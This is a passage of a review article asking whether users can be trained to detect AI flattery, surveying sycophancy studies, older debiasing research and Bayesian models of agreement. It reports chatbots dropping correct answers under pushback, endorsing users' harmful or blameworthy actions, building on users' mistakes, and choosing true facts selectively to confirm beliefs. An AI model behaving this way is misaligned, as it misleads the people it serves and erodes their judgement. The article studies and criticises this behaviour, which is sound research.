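# Can training users to spot AI flattery work? The evidence from debiasing research

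## What AI flattery is, and what training against it has to achieve

AI sycophancy, commonly called AI flattery, is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, praise or defer to a user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. The term mostly concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Public interest in it grew quickly in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after acknowledging that the model had become sycophantic.

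Most work on AI flattery tries to change the models. Another approach is to train users, particularly operators, who use or oversee an AI system at work and are responsible for accepting or rejecting its output. Psychologists call this debiasing training because it tries to reduce a systematic error in a person's judgement without changing the tool or the setting. They have tried it for decades on students, doctors and office staff. Experiments on AI flattery itself are only a year or two old, so much of what we can say about whether training users will work has to come from the older research.

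### A factual kind and a social kind

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. The user objects that it is surely Sydney, and the chatbot apologises and changes its answer to Sydney. This is the least disputed case of sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 model behaviours, and dropping a right answer after the user pushes back got the highest rating.

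Social flattery gives the user no fact to check. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, introduces the term social sycophancy for output that affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. It includes an example from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel or a lapse and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. Readers ruled against the poster because visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's response to the same post cleared the poster and called the intention to clean up "commendable". Such output can flatter users even while contradicting them, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the reply is that they did what was right for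 them.

A model can also flatter less openly, by picking only the arguments that suit the user, leaving a false premise unchallenged, or softening criticism until little of it remains. When Ye and colleagues sorted 70 papers on sycophancy, 44 dealt with open capitulation on checkable claims and only one with implied deference to the user's abilities. In their survey of researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but respondents disagreed a good deal about which behaviours count as sycophancy. This disagreement also affects anyone designing a lesson, because "watch out for flattery" could refer to any of these behaviours.

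### Why training on human approval produces it

Researchers now mostly use the word "flattery" for a pattern in a chatbot's output, without any claim about intent. The usual explanation is the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text. People compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts it to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings are used as a measure of quality, but where raters prefer an answer because it agrees with them, the adjustment makes agreement more likely, whether or not the answer is right. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that this kind of preference training is the primary cause.

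Experiments directly support the step about preferences. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose paper in *Science* in March expanded a preprint of the same title, found that participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that told them they were wrong. This preference seems to have a limit, though. When other experimenters made an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, users found it slightly less useful and enjoyable, which would fit with companies having already settled near the level that people like.

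### How much harm it does

The *Science* paper is the main evidence that flattery harms ordinary users as well as vulnerable ones. Cheng and colleagues first gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, and measured how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans did.

That figure is a gap in percentage points. In relative terms, the models endorsed the user's action more than twice as often as humans did, on average, across 3,027 requests for everyday advice. The human answers endorsed it in 39% of the cases that took a clear side, and the models did so in 77% to 94%, according to the preprint's breakdown. On 2,000 forum posts whose readers had found the poster at fault, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal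 actions, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The rate excludes replies that took no explicit side, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies to the advice questions. As a share of all replies, explicit endorsements fall below the human level for two of the smaller models and stay above it for the other nine. The tests ran between March and August 2025, on models that their makers have since replaced.

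The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined that they had written one of four forum posts about a quarrel, then read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum's readers, who had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the other, people who could recall a real conflict of their own discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows the effect of a sycophantic reply in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

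| Experiment in the study by Cheng and colleagues | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

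Points on a questionnaire are hard to compare across studies, so researchers convert them to effect sizes (d or g). An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The intervals for the live chat imply a spread of about 1.6 points for conviction and 1.9 for repair, so the effect sizes for that one conversation are roughly 0.6 and 0.26.

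Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

These experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the comparison model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", though politely. The difference in the table is therefore between a model that always sides with the user and one that never does. It could come mostly from flattery making people stubborn or mostly from criticism making them contrite, and the study had no group without AI to serve as a baseline. Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a neutral condition among their limits, and report that readers often took their attempts at neutral replies as approval.

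Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without AI, and their result points the other way. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten of thirty decision tasks from an earlier economics study. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, dividing savings between a safe account and a fund, estimating a tax bill, and updating a probability after new evidence. In 24 of the 30 tasks, real money depended on the choice. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or spent up to four minutes discussing the decision with a chatbot built on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

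The chatbot was sycophantic by every measure the economists Conlon and Schwardmann tried. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning, and it tended towards agreement and flattery in all 30 tasks. Yet users with opposite leanings moved closer together after the chat, when they should have moved further apart if they were simply following the chatbot. Without AI, the average choices of the two groups were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chat reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% thought the groups would move apart.

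A narrower gap is not in itself an improvement, because a person's initial leaning can be correct. But on the tasks that had right answers, the chat reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The most likely explanation is that the model's replies, though agreeable, still included things people had overlooked.

People are still susceptible to flattery. In another condition, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The share of its considerations that supported the participant's leaning rose to 77%, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, this version made people more certain of their choices but improved their accuracy less, although the accuracy difference was not significant in every analysis.

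So the two studies conflict less than their abstracts suggest. In both, a more flattering model leaves people closer to their own side than a less flattering one. Cheng and colleagues measured only that difference, using quarrels in which the user's self-image was at stake and asking people what they intended to do. Conlon and Schwardmann compared getting advice, with its flattery and information combined, to getting none. They studied mostly impersonal choices, and they say the results may be worse in domains closer to identity or ego. People are probably better off for asking a chatbot about a tax estimate, but may well not be for asking whether to apologise to a sister.

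The same two economists sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and there was no significant trend in this imbalance from older to newer models since 2024.

They compared how well three ingredients of sycophancy predicted how far a chat moved people: flattering language, expressed agreement and the share of arguments on the user's side. The share of arguments predicted it best and flattering language worst. This minor finding may be their most useful one for training, because a lesson that teaches people to spot compliments would have them watching the least informative of the three signs. Participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a major downside of AI responded to the chats much as everyone else did, so worrying about the problem didn't visibly help.

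### What a person must do to correct a bias

Cheng and colleagues recommend, among other measures, AI literacy programmes that draw attention to sycophancy. To work, such a programme must help users correct for an influence on their own judgement. In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what that requires. A person must know that the influence is there, want to correct for it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their judgement accordingly. Someone who fails to meet any of these conditions keeps the bias or replaces it with a different error.

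AI flattery is difficult on all four counts. It is easy to know that chatbots flatter in general, but users also have to recognise flattery in the reply they are reading, and they often don't. It is also hard to want to correct for flattery, because it is pleasant. In the *Science* experiments, people trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Operators may find this easier, because their job gives them a reason to care whether the output is right.

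Flattery pushes towards what the user already thinks, so its direction is easy to predict, but its size is not. Users can't tell from a reply whether 62% or 77% of the relevant arguments favoured their view, so they don't know how much to discount it. A participant in the economists' experiment who ignored the ordinary chatbot would have missed the gain in accuracy.

Once users spot flattery, they have to adjust for it. They can discount praise, but allowing for an argument the model left out is much harder. Cheng and colleagues analysed the transcripts of the live chats about real conflicts and found that fewer than one in ten of the sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person's point of view. A user who suspects flattery still has to supply that point of view, by asking for it or by thinking it through alone.

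Making people aware of a bias has had mixed results. Wilson and Brekke reviewed experiments that warned people about a source of bias or drew their attention to it, and described "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects" (reprinted in Econlib, 2010). In some studies awareness removed the bias, but in others people corrected too little. One reason may be that people accept the general lesson but exempt themselves. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites earlier work for the claim that decision makers may not recognise their own fallibility until they experience it.

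Medicine has independently developed a similar list. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a doctor who wants to counter a bias must be aware of common biases, detect the one at work, decide to intervene and apply a strategy that reduces the risk, all without becoming paralysed. Avoiding paralysis matters for operators too, because someone who questions every output loses the benefit of using the system.

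These conditions also help in judging a course's content. *Debiasing Through Observational Learning* traces most debiasing lessons back to four strategies that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described in 1982: warning people that a bias is possible, describing its direction, giving them feedback on their own errors, and coaching them over a longer period. The first two make people aware of the bias and its direction. Only feedback can teach them how large their own error tends to be, and only practice is likely to make the adjustment manageable during a working day, but a slide that reads "AI may tell you what you want to hear" provides neither.

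### Three tests for any training

Whether a course meets those conditions has to be tested, and a good score on a quiz at the end is not enough to show that it does. Three tests can distinguish most of the courses that meet them from those that don't.

Training should above all change what people decide when something depends on it, which is a stricter requirement than changing what they know or how they feel about the source. People can trust a source less and still be just as influenced by it. In one of the *Science* experiments, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had, although the text was the same. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but the flattery shifted their sense of being right and their willingness to make amends just as much. A course that lowered people's trust ratings would therefore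 look successful on a questionnaire, but it might not protect anyone from flattery.

Transfer means applying what one has learned to tasks, subjects or settings that differ from those in the training. Researchers call it near transfer if the new case resembles the old ones and far transfer if it does not. Sycophancy takes many forms, which makes transfer difficult. Gemini is the most sycophantic of the models tested on SycEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives way to factual objections, but the least sycophantic of those tested on ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social flattery. Ye and colleagues explain that the two benchmarks measure different behaviours. If a model can resist one form of sycophancy and not another, the same may be true of people's ability to spot it, and a trainee who has learned to catch factual capitulation may not notice a one-sided summary of a dispute with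 a colleague.

Retention is how much of the effect remains after a stated delay. It matters because users may meet flattery long after training. The better debiasing studies have followed people for some time, and *Debiasing Through Observational Learning* cites improved judgements, in the laboratory and in the field, up to three months after training. An operator's job lasts longer than that, but three months is a fair standard for other programmes.

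### Better judgement or more suspicion

A training programme could change real decisions, carry over to new tasks and last for months, and still do harm if it taught people to reject more of everything the AI produced. Ordinary AI advice often improves decisions even when it flatters, so rejecting it can make decisions worse. Evaluations therefore need to separate discrimination, the ability to tell flattering outputs from sound ones, from general suspicion, a greater readiness to reject outputs of every kind.

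Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, does this with two numbers. Give a trainee a mixture of flattering and sound outputs and ask which ones to flag. Let H be the share of flattering outputs that the trainee flags, and F the share of sound outputs that the trainee flags by mistake. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, smaller shares give negative numbers and larger shares positive ones. Discrimination is d′. It is 0 when a person flags flattering and sound outputs at the same rate, and it grows as the two rates separate. The threshold for flagging is c: positive for someone reluctant to flag, negative for someone quick to do so. (Despite the similar symbol, d′ has nothing to do with the effect size d, which compares two groups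 of people.)

Before a course, a hypothetical trainee flags 50% of flattering outputs and 20% of sound ones. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(20%) is −0.84, d′ is 0.84 and c is 0.42. After the course, the trainee flags 70% of flattering outputs but also 38% of sound ones. With z(70%) at 0.52 and z(38%) at −0.31, d′ is 0.83, almost unchanged, while c has fallen to −0.11. The trainee has become more suspicious but no better at telling the two kinds of output apart. An evaluation that used only flattering examples would miss this and show a gain of 20 percentage points. If the trainee had still flagged only 20% of sound outputs, d′ would have risen to 1.37, a real improvement in skill.

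More suspicion is sometimes worth having. Where a missed error could injure a patient, a hospital may accept extra false alarms, though it could probably get much the same shift without a course by telling staff to flag more. In routine work, false alarms add up quickly because most outputs are sound. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 outputs in a month and 100 of them are flattering. After the course, the operator catches 70 of those instead of 50 but wrongly flags 342 sound outputs instead of 180, which is about eight more false alarms for each additional catch.

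## Do people notice flattery, and does noticing protect them?

Teaching people to spot AI flattery helps only if they would otherwise miss it and if noticing it protects them. The evidence that people often miss it is fairly good, though the most direct study is small. Whether noticing it protects them is much less clear. In some experiments, people responded to praise even when they knew it meant nothing.

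### Whether users notice

In the most direct test, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each student worked on one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and did about equally well on open questions. When a student's question contained a mistake, the more sycophantic chatbot tended to build on it and the other tended to correct it.

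Students using the less sycophantic chatbot recovered on average 49.3% of the performance they had lost to the planted errors. Those using the sycophantic one recovered 4.8%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bo and colleagues also coded the students' work for over-reliance, which they defined as asking a question based on a misconception, getting a confirming reply and then applying the bad advice. This took up 47.4% of the working time with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other.

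The size of that gap may not reflect flattery alone, because a separate model with access to the solutions had listed each student's misconceptions for both chatbots. This made the less sycophantic one closer to a tutor with an answer key than to an ordinary chatbot without the flattery.

Afterwards the researchers asked the students to describe any differences between the two chatbots, without hinting that there were any. Seven of the 24 mentioned something related to sycophancy. Five mentioned other things, such as formatting or tone, and twelve had noticed no difference, so 17 of the 24 (71%) missed the sycophancy. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They sensed that they had made less progress with the sycophantic one, but some blamed themselves, including one who attributed the poor result to having asked uninformed questions.

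Knowing about sycophancy in general doesn't seem to have helped much. Twelve of the students described ordinary chatbots contradicting themselves to keep agreeing with the user. Four of those twelve had spotted the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve. The sample is too small to settle the question, but the result isn't encouraging for a course that only tells people the problem exists.

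Many people notice when chatbots flatter them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. The simplest sign users described was stock praise, such as a reply that opens by calling the question beautiful or perfect. Users also ran tests, which took more work. One person who was building a start-up proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and ChatGPT approved them all. Others asked a second model the same question, or reworded it to see whether the answer flipped.

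A forum like this can show how people notice flattery, but not how often, because those who never noticed it had nothing to post. At least one later paper cites the study as evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, but the study did not measure that. Most of these methods of noticing involve doing something beyond reading the reply.

Flattery may leave few visible signs in a reply. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 290,460 replies from 17 models to everyday questions, such as whether a habit is good or bad. The user had always stated a preference against the model's usual view, and the model had either kept that view or reversed it. The researchers built automatic detectors that saw only the reply. The best one averaged 70% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random sound one,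 where guessing gives 50%. Two general-purpose language models with no special training scored 59% and 54%.

People might do better than these detectors. Jiang and colleagues also told the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed the easiest clues. But a reply that has changed to match the user's preference can evidently read much like one that hasn't, and a user who never asked the neutral version of the question has nothing to compare it with.

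The clues people notice may be the wrong ones. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot either shifted towards the participant's opinion or kept giving both sides, and either complimented them or stayed neutral in tone. Each participant talked to one of these four versions, then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

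| Tone of the chatbot | Shifted to the user's view | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People grew suspicious when a chatbot both complimented them and agreed with them, but when it agreed without compliments, they found it more authentic than one that stayed balanced. Going by the reported standard errors, neither difference is convincing alone. The evidence is for the reversal, meaning that compliments changed how agreement affected the ratings. This effect is small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings. If it holds up, it would still be a problem for users, because Conlon and Schwardmann found that flattering language was the weakest predictor of a chatbot's influence and one-sided arguments were the strongest.

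Users may also not mind flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people each use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy or get comments on their writing. One version had instructions to put agreement above accuracy. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing back on factual questions, that version ended up right only 8.7% of the time, against 59.6% for the ordinary model. Participants rated it no lower than the ordinary model on respect, trust or satisfaction. They did mark down the version with instructions to be objective, which was right 81.9% of the time in that test.

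Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 9.5% of the Reddit discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and about 10% expressed positive ones. These figures are rough because they come from counting emotional words. Some of the people who welcomed sycophancy were lonely or recovering from trauma. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, they were well aware of the chatbot's influence but didn't want to correct for it.

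### Knowing that the praise means nothing

In the classic experiment on flattery by machines, *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people played a guessing game with a computer. Miura and Nittono, who later reused the game, describe it in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The player thought of an animal, and the computer tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. When it failed, the player typed in a new question to help it do better next time, and the computer responded.

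One group got praise for their questions and believed it reflected the quality of those questions. A second group got praise after the experimenters told them it had no connection with what they typed. A third got generic feedback. Compared with the third group, the second group felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer. Their responses were much like those of the first group.

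That last comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly one standard deviation or more, so it might have missed a substantial reduction in the effect of praise when people knew it was empty. The finding that empty praise had some effect is better supported by the experiment, but later research has not supported it well.

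Miura and Nittono ran two follow-ups with Japanese students. In the first, 72 students played a quiz against a computer that flattered them, criticised them or made no comment. The computer also sometimes suggested they change an answer. The flattered students didn't like the computer more, or follow its suggestions more often, than the students who got no comment. Some found the praise hard to believe or even irritating, perhaps because they took it as sarcasm.

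The second follow-up used Fogg and Nass's game, with simpler praise and 50 students in the final analysis. Flattered students felt calmer, but they rated the computer about as friendly (4.61 out of 7) as the group that got no messages did (4.58). They didn't rate their own performance or the computer's significantly higher, or volunteer for significantly more work when the computer prompted them to. Miura and Nittono also cite two earlier experiments by other researchers. In one, flattery improved experienced users' mood and their rating of the computer's performance, but didn't make them like it more. In the other, flattery made people like and trust the computer more, but they didn't accept its suggestions more often.

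The older computer studies fairly consistently found that flattery improves mood, but their results on liking conflict, and they provide no evidence that it changes what people do. All of them used canned phrases, which are very different from a chatbot's references to the details of a user's essay or marriage.

In the second follow-up, Miura and Nittono told all the students that the messages were random. Asked afterwards how far the messages had reflected their performance, the students gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 10. Telling people that praise is meaningless doesn't ensure that they believe it, which makes this whole line of research harder to interpret.

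Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested whether flattery still affects people who don't believe it. They used a shop setting, where the motive behind a compliment is usually plain. Participants read a department store's leaflet that praised their fashion sense, according to an account by the researchers' university, HKUST (2010). Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants overwhelmingly classed the praise as flattery meant to sell clothes.

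Chan and Sengupta wanted to separate this considered judgement from a quicker, automatic one. They gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the store, which left little time to correct a first impression, and gave others as long as they liked. The hurried group rated the store far more favourably.

They then tested which judgement determines a later choice. Participants could take a coupon for the flattering store or one for a store whose leaflet hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. Chan and Sengupta attribute this to the correction fading while the warm feeling stays. In a third experiment, bad news about the store, such as high prices, lowered people's considered opinion of it but not their automatic one.

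If this is right, it matters a good deal for training, because an operator might discount a flattering assessment at first and still be influenced by it days later. A test given at the end of a course would not detect that delayed effect.

But people may simply have remembered the flattering leaflet better after three days, and people choosing between coupons tend to pick a familiar name. No one seems to have directly replicated the coupon experiment. The broader theory, that people can hold separate automatic and considered attitudes to the same thing, has also lost some of its support. *Of Two Minds*, a replication project, notes that Heycke and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce one of the theory's most striking demonstrations, in which people came to like someone on reflection but dislike them automatically.

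Chan and Sengupta found that the leaflet's automatic effect was weaker on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities, and stronger on people who had written about something they wanted to change in themselves. Flattery apparently works best on people who need it, which fits the Reddit posts and suggests that some users will be more exposed than others regardless of what they know about it.

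Shoppers can also overcorrect. Insurance Journal (2007) describes experiments by Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke in which people distrusted a sales clerk's compliment even when the clerk obviously had nothing to gain from it. Like the trainee who flags more of everything, they had learned to be suspicious but not to tell a self-interested compliment from an innocent one.

### Why praise of oneself is hard to discount

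Flattery is also harder to judge than most sources of error because the person judging it is the one being flattered. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named it in 2002, after finding that people rated themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American. In one of their follow-up studies, participants who had rated themselves better than their peers still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading about the bias that produces such ratings.

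The usual explanation is that people judge others by what they do and themselves by looking inward. When they check themselves for bias, they find reasons that seem good to them, and they don't feel biased. Someone whose chatbot calls their business plan excellent will probably do much the same. They check whether the plan seems excellent to them, find that it does, and conclude that the praise is correct in this case. They can also believe that chatbots generally flatter people without seeing a contradiction.

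No experiment described here has tested that chain of reasoning with AI, so it remains a plausible guess. But the blind spot seems to matter for training. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) built a questionnaire to measure it in individuals. People with higher scores were more likely to ignore advice and benefited less from a training exercise aimed at a different bias. The scores had little to do with intelligence, so trainers can't assume that intelligent staff are free of it.

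### How much agreement is worth

So far the problems have been psychological. People overlook flattery, enjoy it or think they deserve it. Training can at best help people do as well as someone with none of these weaknesses, so the next question is how well that person could do.

Suppose an operator thinks an invoice is correct but has only a 50% chance of being right. A competent colleague checks it independently and agrees with the operator 80% of the time when the operator is right and 20% of the time when the operator is wrong. If the colleague agrees, the operator should be 80% sure.

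Now replace the colleague with a chatbot. On a share s of occasions it agrees automatically, and otherwise it is exactly as good a judge as the colleague. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the operator is right after the chatbot agrees is

P(right, given agreement) = (0.8 + 0.2s) / (1 + s)

| Automatic agreement (s) | Agrees overall | Chance of being right if it agrees | Chance of being right if it disagrees |
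|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 55% | 75% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 53% | 20% |

The overall agreement rates in the last three rows are realistic. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views on one set of opinion questions 54.8% of the time when told to be objective, 71.7% with no special instructions, and 89.5% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

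Agreement from a chatbot that usually agrees is very weak evidence. Disagreement is equally strong evidence however sycophantic the chatbot is (last column), because automatic agreement never produces it. An operator who discounts everything the chatbot says would also discount its most informative replies.

The example also shows why the size of the discount matters. Suppose the chatbot agrees on five independent points that all bear on the same question. An operator who believes that s is 50% will end up 88% sure, but if s is really 80%, the right figure is 66%. This operator knows about sycophancy and has allowed for it, but is still much too confident. An operator can find out s by asking about things they already know to be wrong and seeing how often the chatbot agrees, which is roughly what the start-up founder on Reddit did.

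### A perfect reasoner who expects sycophancy

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) examined why some people come out of long conversations with chatbots certain of something outlandish. In two well-known cases, the transcripts show that the users came to suspect sycophancy but kept spiralling. To find out whether that has to be a failure of reasoning, the researchers studied a user who must work out the truth and the chatbot's sycophancy at the same time.

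They simulate a user who wants to know whether a statement, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. The statement is correct, but the user initially gives it a 50% chance of being true. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe will say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each one points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
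3. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, with whatever claim would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of its two pieces of evidence at random.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user at any point became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

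In this model, a naive user takes every reply as honest evidence. Almost no naive users spiral with an impartial chatbot, but the rate is already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reaches 50% at π = 1, where the replies contain no information and the user becomes certain of whichever opinion they happened to voice early on. When a user leans one way by chance, the chatbot's reply confirms that opinion, which makes the user more likely to lean the same way in the next round. This happens even though the chatbot isn't trying to persuade the user of anything.

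The informed user knows exactly how the chatbot works except for π, how often it flatters, which the user estimates during the conversation. This is a much better warning than any real user will get. It lowers the rate of spiralling at every level of sycophancy, but when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, the rate stays significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above about 0.6, the rate falls because the chatbot flatters often enough for the user to detect it.

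Moderate sycophancy is harder to catch, probably in part because users stop testing for it. The clearest sign of a sycophantic AI is that the evidence it offers switches sides when the user does. But a user who has drifted to 95% confidence in an opinion voices the opposite one only one time in twenty, so they rarely see this happen.

Restricting a chatbot to true statements helped but didn't solve the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which of its two true facts to mention. Against informed users, this truthful sycophant did more damage than the one that made things up, and the rate of spiralling stayed above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. Operators whose systems cite real documents would not discover this selection by checking that each citation is genuine.

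Bayes' rule limits the risk to informed users more than the paper's title suggests. If users start at 50-50 and are right on average about how sycophantic chatbots are, no more than about one conversation in 99 can ever take them to 99% confidence in a falsehood. This limit follows from a standard result on likelihood ratios, not from the simulations. It applies to the average over all the values of π that the user thought possible, so the risk can be higher for particular values. Naive users have no such limit because they are wrong about the chatbot. On these assumptions, awareness removes most of the danger of false certainty. Chandra and colleagues point out that the remaining risk could still affect many people, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million.

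Awareness of sycophancy also doesn't help the user answer their original question. A user who is aware of it works out that a very sycophantic chatbot's replies are worthless and stays near 50-50. That is the right response, but a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child would still not know what to do.

Chandra and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how robust real people could be, but that holds only within the model's assumptions. The simulated user already knows how strong each kind of evidence is, keeps talking for 100 rounds, and never asks anyone else. Real users reason less well, but they can end the conversation and consult someone else, such as a doctor. The researchers chose plausible numerical settings rather than fitting them to data, although they report that changing the settings altered the overall rates more than the pattern.

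### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a chatbot that selects which examples to show but makes no false claims, and tested their account on people. In their mathematical argument, a user forms a hypothesis h after seeing initial data d₀ and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased source would reply with a new example d₁ drawn from the world, whereas a sycophantic one draws d₁ from the examples one would expect if h were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as if the example came from the world.

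Averaged over many such users, the result is

E[ p(h, given d₀ and d₁) ] = p(h, given d₀)

The average belief after the reply is the same as before it. If 70% of users start with one hypothesis and 30% with another, the chatbot gives each group examples that support its hypothesis, and the split stays at 70 to 30 however long they talk. But each user sees one confirming example after another and grows more certain without getting closer to the truth. This can happen without wishful thinking, but only if users don't know how the chatbot picks its examples.

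Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's number puzzle. Players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Most people guess something like "goes up by two", but in this version the rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, players stated a guess and how confident they were in it, and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence that fitted the rule. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose these sequences.

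| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a fixed list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% |
| Free choice, with instructions to praise the player | 11.8% |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% |
| Free choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Players who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. This is the most quoted result, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned the comparison. Their main planned comparison, between confirming and contradicting sequences, went in the direction they predicted but was not statistically significant. More people also dropped out of the random group than out of any other, about 16% by one measure. Even if everyone who dropped out had failed, about a quarter of that group would still have found the rule.

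The ordinary chatbot, which had not been told to flatter anyone, did about as badly as the one told to confirm every guess, and it raised players' confidence by a similar amount. The version told to lavish praise did, if anything, slightly better. A player on guard against compliments would have no reason to be wary of a chatbot that simply responded to "goes up by two" with 8, 10, 12. That sequence fits both the guess and the real rule. To find out that the guess was wrong, the player would have to ask about a sequence that breaks it, such as 8, 12, 20 or 12, 4, 30, and learn that it also fits the real rule.

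## University courses in statistics and critical thinking

Many players of the number puzzle became more confident in a wrong rule as they saw more examples that fit it. University courses in statistics and critical thinking teach principles meant to prevent such mistakes, and psychologists have tested whether students still apply the principles after the lesson. These courses predate chatbots, but some last a whole semester, so they give an idea of what longer training can do.

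For much of the twentieth century, psychologists expected little from such teaching. *Teaching reasoning* (Nisbett, Fong and colleagues, 1987) describes the prevailing opinion that people may have only subject-specific rules, which would not carry over from one subject to another. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his collaborators argued that people can learn general rules and apply them across subjects. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett) reported large effects from graduate training in psychology and medicine. The group's experiments with short lessons are more relevant here, because few employers can send an operator to graduate school.

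### Twenty-five minutes on sample size

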